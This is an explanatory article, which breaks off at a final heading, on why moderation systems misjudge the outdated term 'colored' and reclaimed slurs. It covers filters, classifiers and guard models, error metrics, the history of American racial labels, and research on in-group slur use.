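# Outdated and Reclaimed Group Terms in Content Moderation: Why Systems Misjudge "Colored" and Reclaimed Slurs

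## How a moderation system judges a word

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do with them. For many years, automated moderation meant spam filters, keyword blacklists and tools that match known illegal images. Artificial intelligence that flags and removes posts has since become the new norm, according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) by the digital-rights group EFF. These systems have particular trouble with group terms, the words that name people by race, ethnicity, caste, sexuality or a similar trait, because the same word can be a neutral name in one sentence and an insult in another.

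An outdated term is a group term that was once standard but most people now avoid. "Colored", for Black Americans, is the usual example. It may offend without being an attack. A slur is a word whose conventional use demeans people for belonging to a group. Some slurs also have a reclaimed use, in which members of the targeted group say the word with pride, affection or solidarity. An outdated term is not a mild slur, and a finding about reclaimed slurs may not hold for "colored".

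Five invented sentences show the difficulty:

- (A) "She joined the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1951."
- (B) "The sign over the fountain read 'Colored'."
- (C) "I'm Coloured, from Cape Town."
- (D) "We don't want colored people on this street."
- (E) "She packed the colored pencils."

Only D is an attack, and it would still be one if "Black" replaced "colored", because the hostility is in the wish to keep people off the street. Sentence A names a civil-rights organisation, B quotes a segregation-era sign, and E is about pencils. In C the speaker uses a self-designation (a name that members of a group use for themselves) that is current in South Africa.

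### From the rule to the appeal

Moderation starts from long written rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 in X's and 26,298 in Meta's. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy forbids content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs", and defines slurs as words that inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation. The definition doesn't treat outdated terms separately, so somebody has to decide whether "colored" meets it.

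In early 2025, a Facebook user in Kenya mocked a post about the former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua, saying that a statement by Gachagua was meant for "tugeges", a reference to his supporters. The Oversight Board, a body outside Meta that hears appeals against the company's decisions, describes the case in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*. Meta had added the word to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024 because it considered the word an insult to the intelligence of the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group. A slur list is a platform's list of words that trigger review or removal in a given language or market. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional teams must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a word before policy teams rule on it, and staff audit the lists once a year.

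Meta's software found the listed word, removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account. The company can set the software to send matches to human reviewers instead. In Kenya it chose automatic removal because of the country's history of ethnic tension around elections.

A moderation system can also use a toxicity classifier to catch posts that contain no listed word. This trained model gives each text a score for how abusive it is likely to seem to people, and the system flags or removes any text that scores above a set threshold. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer.

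The Kenyan user appealed, and a human moderator upheld the removal. The Board found that the reviewers had followed internal guidance, so human review largely repeated the result of the list. Meta's guidance does permit listed words in some settings, such as when speakers use them to describe themselves or condemn them, but when context is missing reviewers "err towards considering the content violating". The user then appealed to the Board, whose experts reported that many Kenyans now used "tugeges" for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty. After the Board's questions, Meta took the word off its list, and it restored the comment on 23 July 2025, five months after the user had posted it. "Tugeges" is neither an outdated term nor a reclaimed slur, so the case is evidence about how a post moves through moderation and about stale lists, but offers little evidence of how Meta would treat sentence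 A.

AI is replacing people in parts of this process. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did about half of Meta's content review by June 2026. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the company's target at more than 90% for some formats by the end of the year. Under the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the final decision on appeals over lost accounts.

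### Four ways to reach a verdict

A word-list filter matches strings of letters. If the list includes "colored" and the filter ignores case, it flags A, B, D and E. It passes C only because C uses the British spelling. Only one of the four flags is correct, and the filter would miss D if "Black" replaced "colored". The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* reports the same weakness in deployed keyword filters, which remove documentation of abuses because they cannot distinguish harmful content from reporting on it.

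People train a classifier by labeling thousands of posts as acceptable or abusive, then adjusting the model until its scores match the labels. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of the conversation. The score is a probability, not a measure of severity. A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would probably find the comment toxic. Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

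OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common, since it is never given the rules, and that changing the policy means retraining it. If a group term appears mostly in the abusive examples, the word alone can raise a post's score, and A and B may then score closer to D than they should.

Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *DynaGuard* (2025) prints a prompt for Llama Guard, one such model. The prompt lists fifteen categories of unsafe content, followed by the conversation. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, name the categories on the second. The tenth category is the single word "Hate", with no guidance on quotation or on who is speaking.

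*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller and more flexible design. The operator supplies a yes/no question, such as whether a message contains hate speech against a racial group, together with the post. The model computes one raw value for the answer "yes" and one for "no", and a formula turns the two into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the value for "yes" is 1 higher than the value for "no", the score is about 0.73, and any score above 0.5 counts as a violation. The result depends on the question as well as the post. Sentence B is likely to get a yes if the question is "Does this text contain an offensive term for Black people?" but not if it is "Does this text attack Black people?"

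A general-purpose language model can do the same work without special training if the operator gives it a policy prompt, which states the moderation rules in plain language. The model reads the rules and the post and gives a verdict, often with reasons. An operator can add a sentence that exempts historical names and see at once whether the verdict on A changes. When Majumdar and colleagues added each rule's scope and exceptions to bare label descriptions, models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1, a measure explained below, rose by up to 25%. Llama Guard did not improve in this way even with the whole policy in its prompt. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of eight language-model systems on reclaimed slurs, found that only those with their policy in the prompt could be steered.

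The older methods remain in use because they cost less. OpenAI reports that its policy-reading models are too slow and expensive to run easily on everything a platform carries, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. In some areas, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content goes to the slower model, so a post the classifiers miss never reaches it.

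### Counting the errors

A system can make two kinds of errors. A false positive is an acceptable text that the system flags, and a false negative is an abusive text that it misses. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 posts, 50 of which are abusive. The invented counts below show its results at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Abusive, flagged | Acceptable, flagged (false positives) | Abusive, missed (false negatives) | Acceptable, left up |
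|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 910 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 945 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive. At the lower threshold, it is 40 out of 80, or 0.50. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the system flags, which here is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.62 in this case, and it falls towards zero if either measure does.

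Raising the threshold to 0.8 flags 35 fewer acceptable posts but misses 20 more abusive ones. Precision rises to 0.80, while recall falls to 0.40 and F1 to 0.53. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some acceptable posts score higher than some abusive ones. Whoever sets the threshold therefore chooses which error to tolerate. Coral, a comment system for news sites, uses 0.8 by default and lets each publisher change it.

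Plain agreement with human judges is a poor guide when abuse is rare. The classifier agrees with them on 95% of posts at the lower threshold, and so would a filter that never flagged anything. Chance-corrected agreement deals with this. Cohen's kappa, the commonest version for two judges, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two judges would reach if each flagged posts at random, at their usual rate. In the example, the classifier flags 8% of posts and the human flags 5%, so chance agreement is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.95, or 0.878, and kappa is 0.59. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the filter that flags nothing. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and can handle more than two judges and missing ratings. Neither statistic measures whether the judges are right. Two annotators from the out-group (people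 to whom a slur does not refer) might agree closely and both misread a reclaimed use.

Majumdar and colleagues report real values for all of these. Two of them labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts and reached a kappa of 0.813. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, only 2.7% were unsafe. On that sample, Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22, so all its flags were correct but it missed most of the posts the annotators had labelled unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the written policy in its prompt, had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60. It caught far more unsafe posts, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. The posts covered every kind of violation, from pornography to threats, so these figures are not error rates for group terms.

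Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is a mistake. The figure pools all policy areas and does not measure recall. A platform could also raise its precision by removing only the clearest cases, without getting any better at understanding language.

Meta moved some way in that direction in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking down a post (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, with little change in the prevalence of most violations. However, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07%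 to 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta had also cut back its use of automation in the same months, so these changes can't be attributed to the higher threshold alone.

### Speaker, date and purpose

If A and D get the same score, moving the threshold won't separate them. A system needs information beyond the word itself, and the first thing it needs is who is speaking. C is an ordinary statement from a member of the in-group, the people the term names. A stranger who applied the same label to a Black American would be doing something different. The speaker can matter even more with reclaimed slurs. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes an Instagram clip in which a Greek drag performer used the local equivalent of the f-slur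 about themselves. Meta removed the clip and restored it only after the Board raised the case.

The second question is when the text was written. "The colored school opens on Monday" is standard usage in a newspaper from the years when "colored" was the normal term, but jarring in a school notice today. Dates matter for slurs too. For example, "tugeges" had a narrower sense during Kenya's 2022 elections than it had by 2025.

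The third question is whether the writer uses the word or mentions it. A writer uses a group term to say something about people, as in D, and mentions it when quoting, naming or discussing the word itself, as in B with the sign. A is similar to B, since anyone who writes about the association has to write its name. None of these questions applies to E, because "colored" is not a group term there, and no plausible answer to them would excuse D.

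A post often lacks the context needed to judge a word. A word list ignores context anyway, and a classifier that receives only the text can use only what the text reveals. An operator can add the author's profile, the date or the surrounding thread to a language model's prompt, if the platform has them and is willing to use them. Facebook and Instagram now let users explain the context, but only when they appeal, after the post has been removed.

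## "Colored": from self-designation to outdated term

"Colored" was a respectable name for Black Americans for most of the nineteenth century and some decades after. From the 1830s, free Black people used it in the names of their political conventions. In July 2023, the US House of Representatives struck the phrase "colored people" from the record of a debate because a member objected to it. Anyone who moderates the word has to handle both the respectable use and the objectionable one, as well as text written while the word's status was changing.

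### A name people chose

The Oxford English Dictionary dates the racial sense of "colored" to 1758, when an English translator of Antonio de Ulloa's *A Voyage to South America* used it for the Spanish *mujeres de color*. Americans adopted it in the early nineteenth century. Smith's *Changing Racial Labels* (1992), a history based on polls, newspapers and the names of Black organisations, describes it as the dominant term by the middle and late nineteenth century. Both Black and white Americans accepted it, and it included people of mixed ancestry.

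Accounts differ on who favoured "colored" after the Civil War. The usual account is that freed people adopted it as a term of racial pride, but Smith cites some evidence that the newly freed leaned towards "Negro" while families free before the war preferred "colored". Romano, in *What's in a Word?*, a historian's guide for students, dates the Colored Conventions from the 1830s to the 1870s, so free Black Americans were already organising under the word a generation before slavery ended.

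Official use of "colored" grew alongside its use as a self-designation. In 1863 the War Department set up a Bureau of Colored Troops to manage the Union army's Black regiments. The bureau's name is evidence of the army's usage, but it doesn't establish what the recruits called themselves.

The names of associations are better evidence of what Black people called themselves, especially when Black people chose the names. Black women chose "Colored" for their national association of clubs in 1896. The founders of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) also chose the word in 1909, but most of them were white, as William Barber, a regional president of the association, noted in WRAL's *Ask Anything*. Barber said "colored" was one of the more respected names in general use at the time, compared with the "grotesque" alternatives. The association has since debated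 the name internally but has kept it, partly out of respect for the founders.

### The word on the sign

Segregation laws also used the word. Louisiana's railway law of 1890 required "equal but separate accommodations for the white, and colored races", and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896. For the next seven decades, signs reading "Colored" marked waiting rooms, fountains and ticket windows across the South, and they are much of the reason the word is offensive today.

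The officials who put up segregation signs used "colored" because it was the ordinary polite word, rather than an insult. Signs reading "Black" would have excluded the same people.

The literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr., who grew up in segregated West Virginia, tells of a white man who called Gates's father George despite knowing his name. "He calls all colored people George," his father explained. The insult was being called "George". His father used "colored people" as a plain term for his own group, at a time when the law and local custom also used it to keep his family out of restaurants and hotels.

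The objection to "colored" began with what segregationists did to the people it named, which makes it different from a word normally used to insult. An NAACP resolution calls the N-word "derogatory, degrading, dehumanizing" and one of the most offensive words in history. That objection is to the word itself, regardless of who prints it or where.

### What the census forms said

People often use the census to date these words, but popular accounts of it conflict. According to one common account, the first twelve censuses, up to 1900, counted "colored" people and the next six counted "negroes". CBS News' *Census Bureau will drop the word "Negro" from its forms* (2013) dates the first use of "Negro" to 1900, while USAFacts' *How the Census collected race and ethnicity data from 1790 to 2020* dates it to 1930.

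Most of the conflict disappears once the forms are set beside the published tables. The Census Bureau has its own history of the categories, and two sets of orders to census-takers survive in print, the *1850 Census Instructions to Marshals and Assistant Marshals of the United States* and the *1900 Census Instructions to Enumerators*. Together with later forms they give this sequence:

| Census | Wording for Black Americans |
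|---|---|
| 1820 | "Free Colored Persons" (a new category, separate from enslaved people) |
| 1850 | Under "Color": B for black, M for mulatto, blank for white |
| 1890 | "Quadroon" and "Octoroon" added |
| 1900 | B for "black (negro or negro descent)" |
| 1930 | "Negro" as a code of its own |
| 1970 | "Black" added to the "Negro" category |
| 2000 and 2010 | "Black, African Am., or Negro" |
| 2020 | "Negro" dropped |

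The early censuses used "colored" as an entry for free people, but by 1850 census-takers were writing B or M instead. Pew Research Center's *What Census Calls Us* (2020) gives the same order, with "black" replacing "colored" and "Negro" appearing later. The word "colored" lasted much longer in the published totals. *Population of the United States at Each Census, From 1790 to 1900* divides the people of Maine into white and "colored" for every census up to 1890, including those in which census-takers did not write "colored" on the forms.

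Those totals are not always counts of Black Americans alone, either. *Colored population in 1890*, an 1892 Census Bureau bulletin, grouped people of African descent with Chinese, Japanese and "civilized Indians" under that heading.

There is a case for both 1900 and 1930 as the date the census adopted "Negro". In 1900 the term explained the code for "black", and in 1930 it became the code. Neither date shows when Black Americans preferred it. According to *Historical Census Statistics on Population Totals by Race, 1790 to 1990* (Gibson and Jung, 2002), through 1950 census-takers mostly decided a person's race by looking, so the older categories record official habits.

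### "Negro" and the schoolboy's letter

Leaders such as Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois promoted "Negro" from the late nineteenth century. Advocates preferred it because it worked as both a noun and an adjective, whereas "colored" needed "people" after it, and because it named one group, whereas "colored" could also include Asian Americans. They also wanted a word for a new way of thinking about the race, and were content to let "colored" remain associated with the old South. Smith finds that by the 1930s "Negro" was the preferred term and "colored" had begun to sound dated. Among national Black associations founded after 1940 and still active in 1990, he finds none with "Colored" in its title.

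"Colored" was already old-fashioned among Black organisations about thirty years before segregation signs came down, so segregation can't be the whole reason the term fell out of use.

"Negro" had opponents too. In 1928 a high-school sophomore named Roland Barton wrote to *The Crisis*, the NAACP's magazine, to ask why it called Black people "Negroes". Barton considered it a white man's word, no better than the N-word, and hoped it would be gone by the time he grew up. Teaching American History's *The Name "Negro"* reprints the letter with the reply from Du Bois, who edited the magazine.

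Du Bois told Barton that he was mistaking names for things, and wrote, "It is not the name—it's the Thing that counts." He argued that people who despised Negroes would not despise them less under the name "colored" or "Afro-Americans". Nobody could change a name at will, he wrote, because names are habits, and even "English" and "French" had started as nicknames or accidents that long use made accurate. He also rejected calling everyone "Americans", because Black Americans were still shut out of full citizenship and needed a word for themselves in order to talk about it.

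The boy objected to "Negro" but not to the "Colored" in the association's name. Du Bois thought "Negro" was the better and more logical term, yet he still wrote of "a colored newspaper" in the same reply.

Two years later, Du Bois (1930) reported in *The Capital N* that the NAACP had sent more than 700 letters to publishers asking them to capitalise "Negro". The *New York Times* agreed that year and described the change as a recognition of "racial self-respect". The campaign is in tension with Du Bois's advice to Barton but doesn't quite contradict it. He had denied that a new name could cure contempt, but people could still show contempt in how they wrote an existing name, as they did by writing "negro" in lower case while capitalising "German".

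Smith also quotes a later, more pessimistic version of the argument from Evan Kemp, a disability-rights advocate. Kemp said that as long as society demeans a group, any name for it will take on demeaning connotations and need replacing every generation or so. Kemp and Du Bois agree about the cause but differ on whether changing the name is worth the trouble. Smith thinks it is, because labels affect how people inside and outside a group respond to it.

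Du Bois's argument works well for an openly hostile sentence, which stays hostile when the name changes. It applies less well to a neutral sentence written after the group has settled on another name. By then, readers can infer something about the writer from the choice of word, if only that the writer has not kept up with the change.

### "Black" and "African American"

In the 1960s "Negro" fell out of favor, as "colored" had earlier. Younger activists, among them Stokely Carmichael of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, attacked it as a name white people had imposed and promoted "Black" in its place. In his "I Have a Dream" speech of 1963, before the change took hold, Martin Luther King said "Negro" fifteen times. He said "black" four times, each time paired with "white".

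In May 1969 Gallup asked a national sample of Black Americans which names they liked most and least:

| Name | Like most | Like least |
|---|---|---|
| Negroes | 38% | 11% |
| Colored people | 20% | 32% |
| Blacks | 19% | 26% |
| Afro-Americans | 10% | 11% |

More respondents opposed "colored people" than any other term, yet one in five liked it best, slightly more than chose "Blacks". Opinion then changed very quickly, and by 1974 a clear majority preferred "Black". Pollsters followed this shift. By Smith's adjusted count, the share of national survey questions about race that used "Black" rose from 2.6% in the late 1960s to 84.1% in the early 1970s.

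Younger Black Americans were more likely to object to "Negro" and "colored". In a national survey of Black Americans in 1979–80, 32.5% of those born before 1933 found the terms unacceptable, compared with 48% of those born between 1933 and 1942 and 64% of those born later. Most of the oldest group, who had lived longest under segregation, had not rejected the terms. The figures cover the two words together, so they don't measure objections to "colored" alone.

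Black leaders revived the old name "African American" at a meeting in Chicago in December 1988. Jesse Jackson, the group's spokesman, argued that it tied Black Americans to a heritage and a place, as "Italian American" did for others. The name spread without replacing "Black". In Gallup's *Black or African American?* polls between 1991 and 2007, most respondents said it didn't matter which term people used, and 64% still said so in 2019. These results depend heavily on how the question is worded. When a survey of Black workers around 1999 left out the "doesn't matter" option, respondents split 48% to 49% between the two terms.

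"Black" has been standard for more than fifty years, longer than Kemp's rule would suggest. The cycle may have slowed because Black Americans' position has improved, which would be consistent with Kemp's theory, but polls about names cannot show whether that is the reason.

### Is "colored" a slur?

Some reference works now call "colored" a slur, or come close to doing so. Oxford's online dictionary noted in 2012 that people widely regarded "coloured" as offensive except in historical contexts. Public reactions also suggest that people find the word offensive.

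In the 2023 House debate, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, defended an amendment to a defence bill by saying it had nothing to do with whether "colored people or Black people" could serve. Joyce Beatty, an Ohio Democrat and former chair of the Congressional Black Caucus, called the phrase offensive and asked the House to strike it. Crane offered to change it to "people of color", but Beatty insisted on removing it, and no member objected. Crane later said he had misspoken.

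British politicians and officials have made the same mistake. In 2019 the cabinet minister Amber Rudd said in a radio discussion of online abuse of the Labour politician Diane Abbott that it was worst for "a coloured woman". Abbott called the phrase outdated and offensive, and Rudd apologised. Greg Clarke, the chairman of the English Football Association, resigned in November 2020 on the same day he referred to "coloured footballers" before a parliamentary committee. He had also made remarks about South Asian and gay people, among others, at the hearing, so his resignation cannot be attributed to that phrase alone.

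The best-known statement that "colored" is not offensive came from the NAACP, after several outlets reported in November 2008 that the actress Lindsay Lohan had called Barack Obama the "first colored president" in a television interview. Fox News called the term derogatory. Access Hollywood, which broadcast the interview, said the word was unintelligible, so it is not certain that Lohan said it. Carla Sims, the NAACP's communications director, told a newspaper that "colored" was not derogatory and that the organization's founders had chosen it as the most positive description in common use. "It's outdated and antiquated but not offensive," she said.

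Sims was one official answering a reporter, for an organisation that has "Colored" in its name and an obvious interest in defending it. The answer is also too sweeping about how people feel, since Abbott and Beatty were offended and plenty of others would be. But its first half is sound and doesn't depend on the second.

"Offensive" describes how listeners react, whereas a slur demeans people by its conventional use, so a word can offend without being a slur. In the 1969 poll, 26% of Black Americans liked "Blacks" least of the names offered, but nobody would now conclude that it was a slur that year. Rudd's remark is hard to explain if "coloured" is a slur, because she was expressing sympathy for Abbott. Had she used the N-word instead, the remark would have attacked the person she meant to defend. Abbott objected to the choice of words, which she called "outdated" among other things.

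Romano makes the same distinction. Her guide lists "Negro or Colored" among outdated terms, many of them rejected by the people they describe, and covers slurs under a separate heading. She advises students to avoid both in their own voice. They may keep an outdated term that is part of an organisation's name, but she asks them to consider whether to quote a slur at all.

A better argument than the dictionary labels for treating "colored" as an insult is that some people use it as one. Somebody who knows that Black people dropped the word, and says it to their faces anyway, may well mean to put them back in the social position they had in 1950. The listener is right to take that as an insult. But the insult depends on the speaker's knowledge and intent, so it would be a mistake to read it into a grandmother's letter or the minutes of a church. "Outdated term" describes the word better, though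 a person can use an outdated term to wound.

How "colored" is categorized matters under Meta's rule, which defines slurs as words that inherently exclude and intimidate. A moderator could easily decide that "colored" meets this definition when thinking of segregation signs, but not when thinking of the Colored Conventions, where Black delegates used the word to include people.

### Why this is not reclamation

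Reclaimed words normally start as insults, which the people they target then take over. Theories of how this works disagree about nearly everything except that the words start as insults. "Colored" began as a polite name that Black Americans used for themselves, then became dated, and later came to offend many of them. A Black writer who uses it today, as Gates did in calling a memoir *Colored People*, is usually recalling the period when it was the normal word, not reversing an insult.

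"Black" comes closer to the usual pattern. In 1963, Black and white college students rated the phrase "black person" well below "Negro", and Smith reports that some people heard "black" as derogatory. The slogan "Black is beautiful" was a deliberate response to that. By 1969, Black students rated the word "black" more favourably than they had in 1963.

### Words that look alike, and words that moved

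"People of color" is a separate term from "colored people", though Crane treated it as a polite respelling. The 1807 act of Congress that banned the import of slaves already referred to any "negro, mulatto, or person of colour". The current use began in the late 1970s, when activists, especially in the women's movement, adopted the term as a common name for Black, Latina, Asian and Native American women who wanted to work together. It spread from there, and Romano lists it as a modern replacement for "minorities". Because it is meant to cover many groups, it is a poor substitute when a writer means Black people specifically.

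In southern Africa, "Coloured" (usually capitalized) is a current term, distinct from "Black", for communities whose ancestors include the indigenous Khoisan peoples, enslaved people from Asia and other parts of Africa, and European settlers. Many of these communities are in and around Cape Town. The apartheid government made it a legal category in the Population Registration Act of 1950, which defined a coloured person as someone who was neither white nor "a native". Officials used that label to decide where people could live and whom they could marry.

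In South Africa's 2022 census, about 8% of the population, some five million people, still identified as Coloured. Others reject the name. The Black Consciousness movement of the 1970s urged everyone oppressed by apartheid to call themselves Black, some people still say "so-called Coloured", and some prefer to identify as Khoisan. South Africans still debate the name, and American usage has no bearing on that debate. When the South African singer Tyla described herself as Coloured, some American listeners took it for a slur, and in 2024 she had to explain that the word had a different meaning in South Africa. A moderator who knew only the American history would misread the sentence "I'm Coloured, from Cape Town" in the same way.

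The acceptability of "Negro" and "queer" has changed in opposite directions. "Queer" was a common insult for gay people through much of the twentieth century. Activists took it up defiantly around 1990, and Romano's table now lists it among the preferred alternatives to "homosexual", although some older gay people still dislike it. The NAACP once fought to have "Negro" capitalised, but the Census Bureau later dropped the term because, as CBS News reported, many Black Americans saw it as "offensive and outdated".

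Even then, some people still used the word for themselves. The bureau had kept "Negro" on its forms because research in the 1990s found older people who still identified with it. In the 2000 census, about 56,000 people wrote it in by hand under "some other race", according to *The Word "Negro"* (Groves, 2010), a post in which the bureau's director apologised to those the term had offended. More than half of those who wrote it in were under 45.

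## Reclaimed slurs: does knowing the speaker settle the meaning?

"Queer" has moved so far from its origins as an insult that universities use it in course titles, but most reclaimed slurs have not moved that far. A gay man may greet a friend with the same f-slur that a bigot shouts from a passing car, but only the bigot is attacking anyone. The obvious explanation is that the gay man belongs to the group the slur targets and the bigot doesn't. If so, a moderation system that knew who was speaking could leave the greeting up and remove the shout.

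### Ban, echo or second meaning

Philosophers of language agree that it matters who says a slur, but they disagree about why. In *Slurring Words* (2013), Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs offend because the words are banned, not because of what they mean. The ban applies to everyone except members of the targeted group, who can use the word among themselves. As evidence, Anderson and Lepore point out that slurs still offend when they are negated. "He isn't a thief" accuses nobody of theft, but putting "not" in front of a slur doesn't remove the offence. Many people also object to slurs inside quotation marks.

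Against this view, people usually ban words that already hurt, so the ban seems to result from the offence rather than cause it. The exemption also fails to explain why a gay man saying the f-slur to a friend is a sign of affection, though it does explain why he can say it without giving offence.

Claudia Bianchi's *Slurs and Appropriation* (2014) explains the affection by treating reclaimed use as something close to irony. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a downpour echoes a hope or a forecast while making clear that they don't believe it. Similarly, the gay man echoes people who use the f-slur in earnest, and his friend can tell from the setting that he rejects their view. The word keeps its hostile meaning, and the joke depends on it. This explanation works less well for routine use. People who regularly say the n-word to their friends don't seem to be mocking anybody, and a course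 title with "queer" in it isn't ironic. Bianchi could reply that repetition turns the echo into a habit, but then the habit explains how people use the word now.

Robin Jeshion, in *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), argues that reclamation gives a word a second conventional meaning, as "mouth" has one meaning for faces and another for rivers. Jeshion also separates two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the word to express pride in the group and present the word as an acceptable name for it, as happened with "queer" and "Black". In insular reclamation, they use the word for camaraderie among themselves, but it remains an unacceptable way to refer to the group, with the n-word as the standard example. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) adopted this distinction in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a study of how in-group members judge slurs.

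Any theory that gives reclaimed slurs a second meaning must explain why outsiders can't use it, since speakers can normally choose whichever meaning they want. Anybody can talk about the mouth of a river, so it is unclear why an outsider can't use the friendly meaning of the n-word. Jeshion's distinction helps, because outsiders can say "queer" in its newer sense. But for insular words, the theory needs a rule that reserves the friendly meaning for group members, and that rule looks a lot like Anderson and Lepore's ban.

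Suppose a straight man warmly calls a gay friend the f-slur at the friend's birthday party. On Anderson and Lepore's account, he has broken the ban on the word, and his warmth is at best an excuse. On Bianchi's account, the answer depends on whether the guests can tell that he rejects the bigot's view. They may know this if he is an old friend, but could hardly know it if he is a stranger. If the f-slur is an insular word, Jeshion's account implies that it has a friendly meaning he isn't entitled to use, though he could have said "queer" without trouble.

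There is still little experimental evidence on this dispute. A linguistics talk, *Don't you know that you're toxic?* (2025), presented measurements of how people process reclaimed slurs in real time. Reclamation weakened the slurs' force substantially but did not erase it, and the weakening appeared while people were still taking in the sentence. The remaining force fits Bianchi's view that the hostile meaning is still there. The early timing may fit Jeshion's view better, since people could be retrieving a meaning they already know, but quick recognition of irony would produce much the same result.

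Reclaimed use may also be too varied for one theory to explain. *Development and validation of the Motivation for Language Reclamation Scale (MLRS)* describes two studies of gay people in Poland, with 362 and 141 participants, that supported three separate motives: regaining control, humour, and strengthening ties within the community. Irony explains the humour more naturally than it explains the strengthening of ties.

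Group membership isn't enough to make a use friendly under any of these accounts. A gay man who contemptuously calls a more effeminate man the f-slur isn't echoing a view he rejects or using the word's friendly meaning. An exemption from a ban on the word wouldn't permit him to use it as an insult, either. Membership makes a friendly reading possible, but whether that reading is correct depends on the rest of the situation.

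### The argument for an in-group exemption

Moderation policy can't wait for the philosophers, and there is a simple proposal available:

1. When members of the targeted group use a slur among themselves or about themselves, the use is acceptable.
2. Members agree on which uses are acceptable.
3. A moderation system can know who is a member.
4. Therefore the system should allow in-group use.

The argument for exempting group members can hold even if its premises sometimes fail. If nearly all in-group uses were harmless and a system could usually identify members, an exemption would restore many wrongly removed posts but miss a few attacks. Meta's exception for people who use a listed word about themselves is a narrow version of this exemption. Whether an exemption is justified depends on how often each premise fails and who is harmed when it does.

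### Acceptable to the people who hear it?

A member of the group a slur targets can use it in a friendly way and still upset somebody. Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska (2026), in *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires*, tested this in three experiments in Poland, with 489, 242 and 181 participants. Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, describes how the experiments worked.

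The 489 participants in the first experiment were heterosexual adults who believed they were rating software that cleans up recordings made in crowded places. Some heard neutral statements about gay people. Others heard an anti-gay slur, and the researchers told half of these listeners that the recording came from a pride parade and the other half that it came from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then heard new recordings of ordinary anti-gay hate speech, rated how offensive they were, and answered questions about accepting gay people as neighbours or relatives.

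Conservative and moderate listeners rated the later hate speech as less offensive if they had heard the "pride parade" slur rather than neutral clips. They also expressed less acceptance of gay people, which the researchers attribute to the drop in sensitivity. Liberal listeners showed no significant effect. The drop in sensitivity appeared again in the second experiment, which repeated the procedure with 242 conservative heterosexuals.

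The third experiment tested 181 gay people. Their mood fell about as much after they heard the slur in a pride setting as it did after ordinary hate speech. Software that reads facial expressions also detected similar levels of negative emotion. Hearing the reclaimed version first didn't protect them from later insults. However, neither version increased their internalised homophobia or reduced their sense of personal power.

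Puchała and colleagues conclude that the harms of reclaimed homophobic language may outweigh its benefits, which is a strong conclusion to draw from these experiments. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so the loss of sensitivity could have been large or barely detectable. The researchers also created the reclaimed condition by telling people where a recording came from. A clip that could pass for either a pride parade or a hostile crowd probably lacked the warmth, laughter and familiar voices by which people recognise reclaimed use among friends. Gay participants heard strangers say a slur with one line of explanation, so it isn't surprising that many disliked it. The study also covered only homophobic language in a country where public hostility to gay people is common, so it offers little guidance about the n-word in the United States.

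These findings weaken the claim that in-group use is harmless, but they don't show that it is hate speech. Platforms have to judge a post by more than its effect on the least sympathetic listener, and no experiment here measured what gay users lose when a platform deletes their jokes. The findings matter more for deciding where to show a post, because a joke between friends and a clip recommended to a million strangers have different audiences, even when the speaker and the word are the same.

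### Do members agree with each other?

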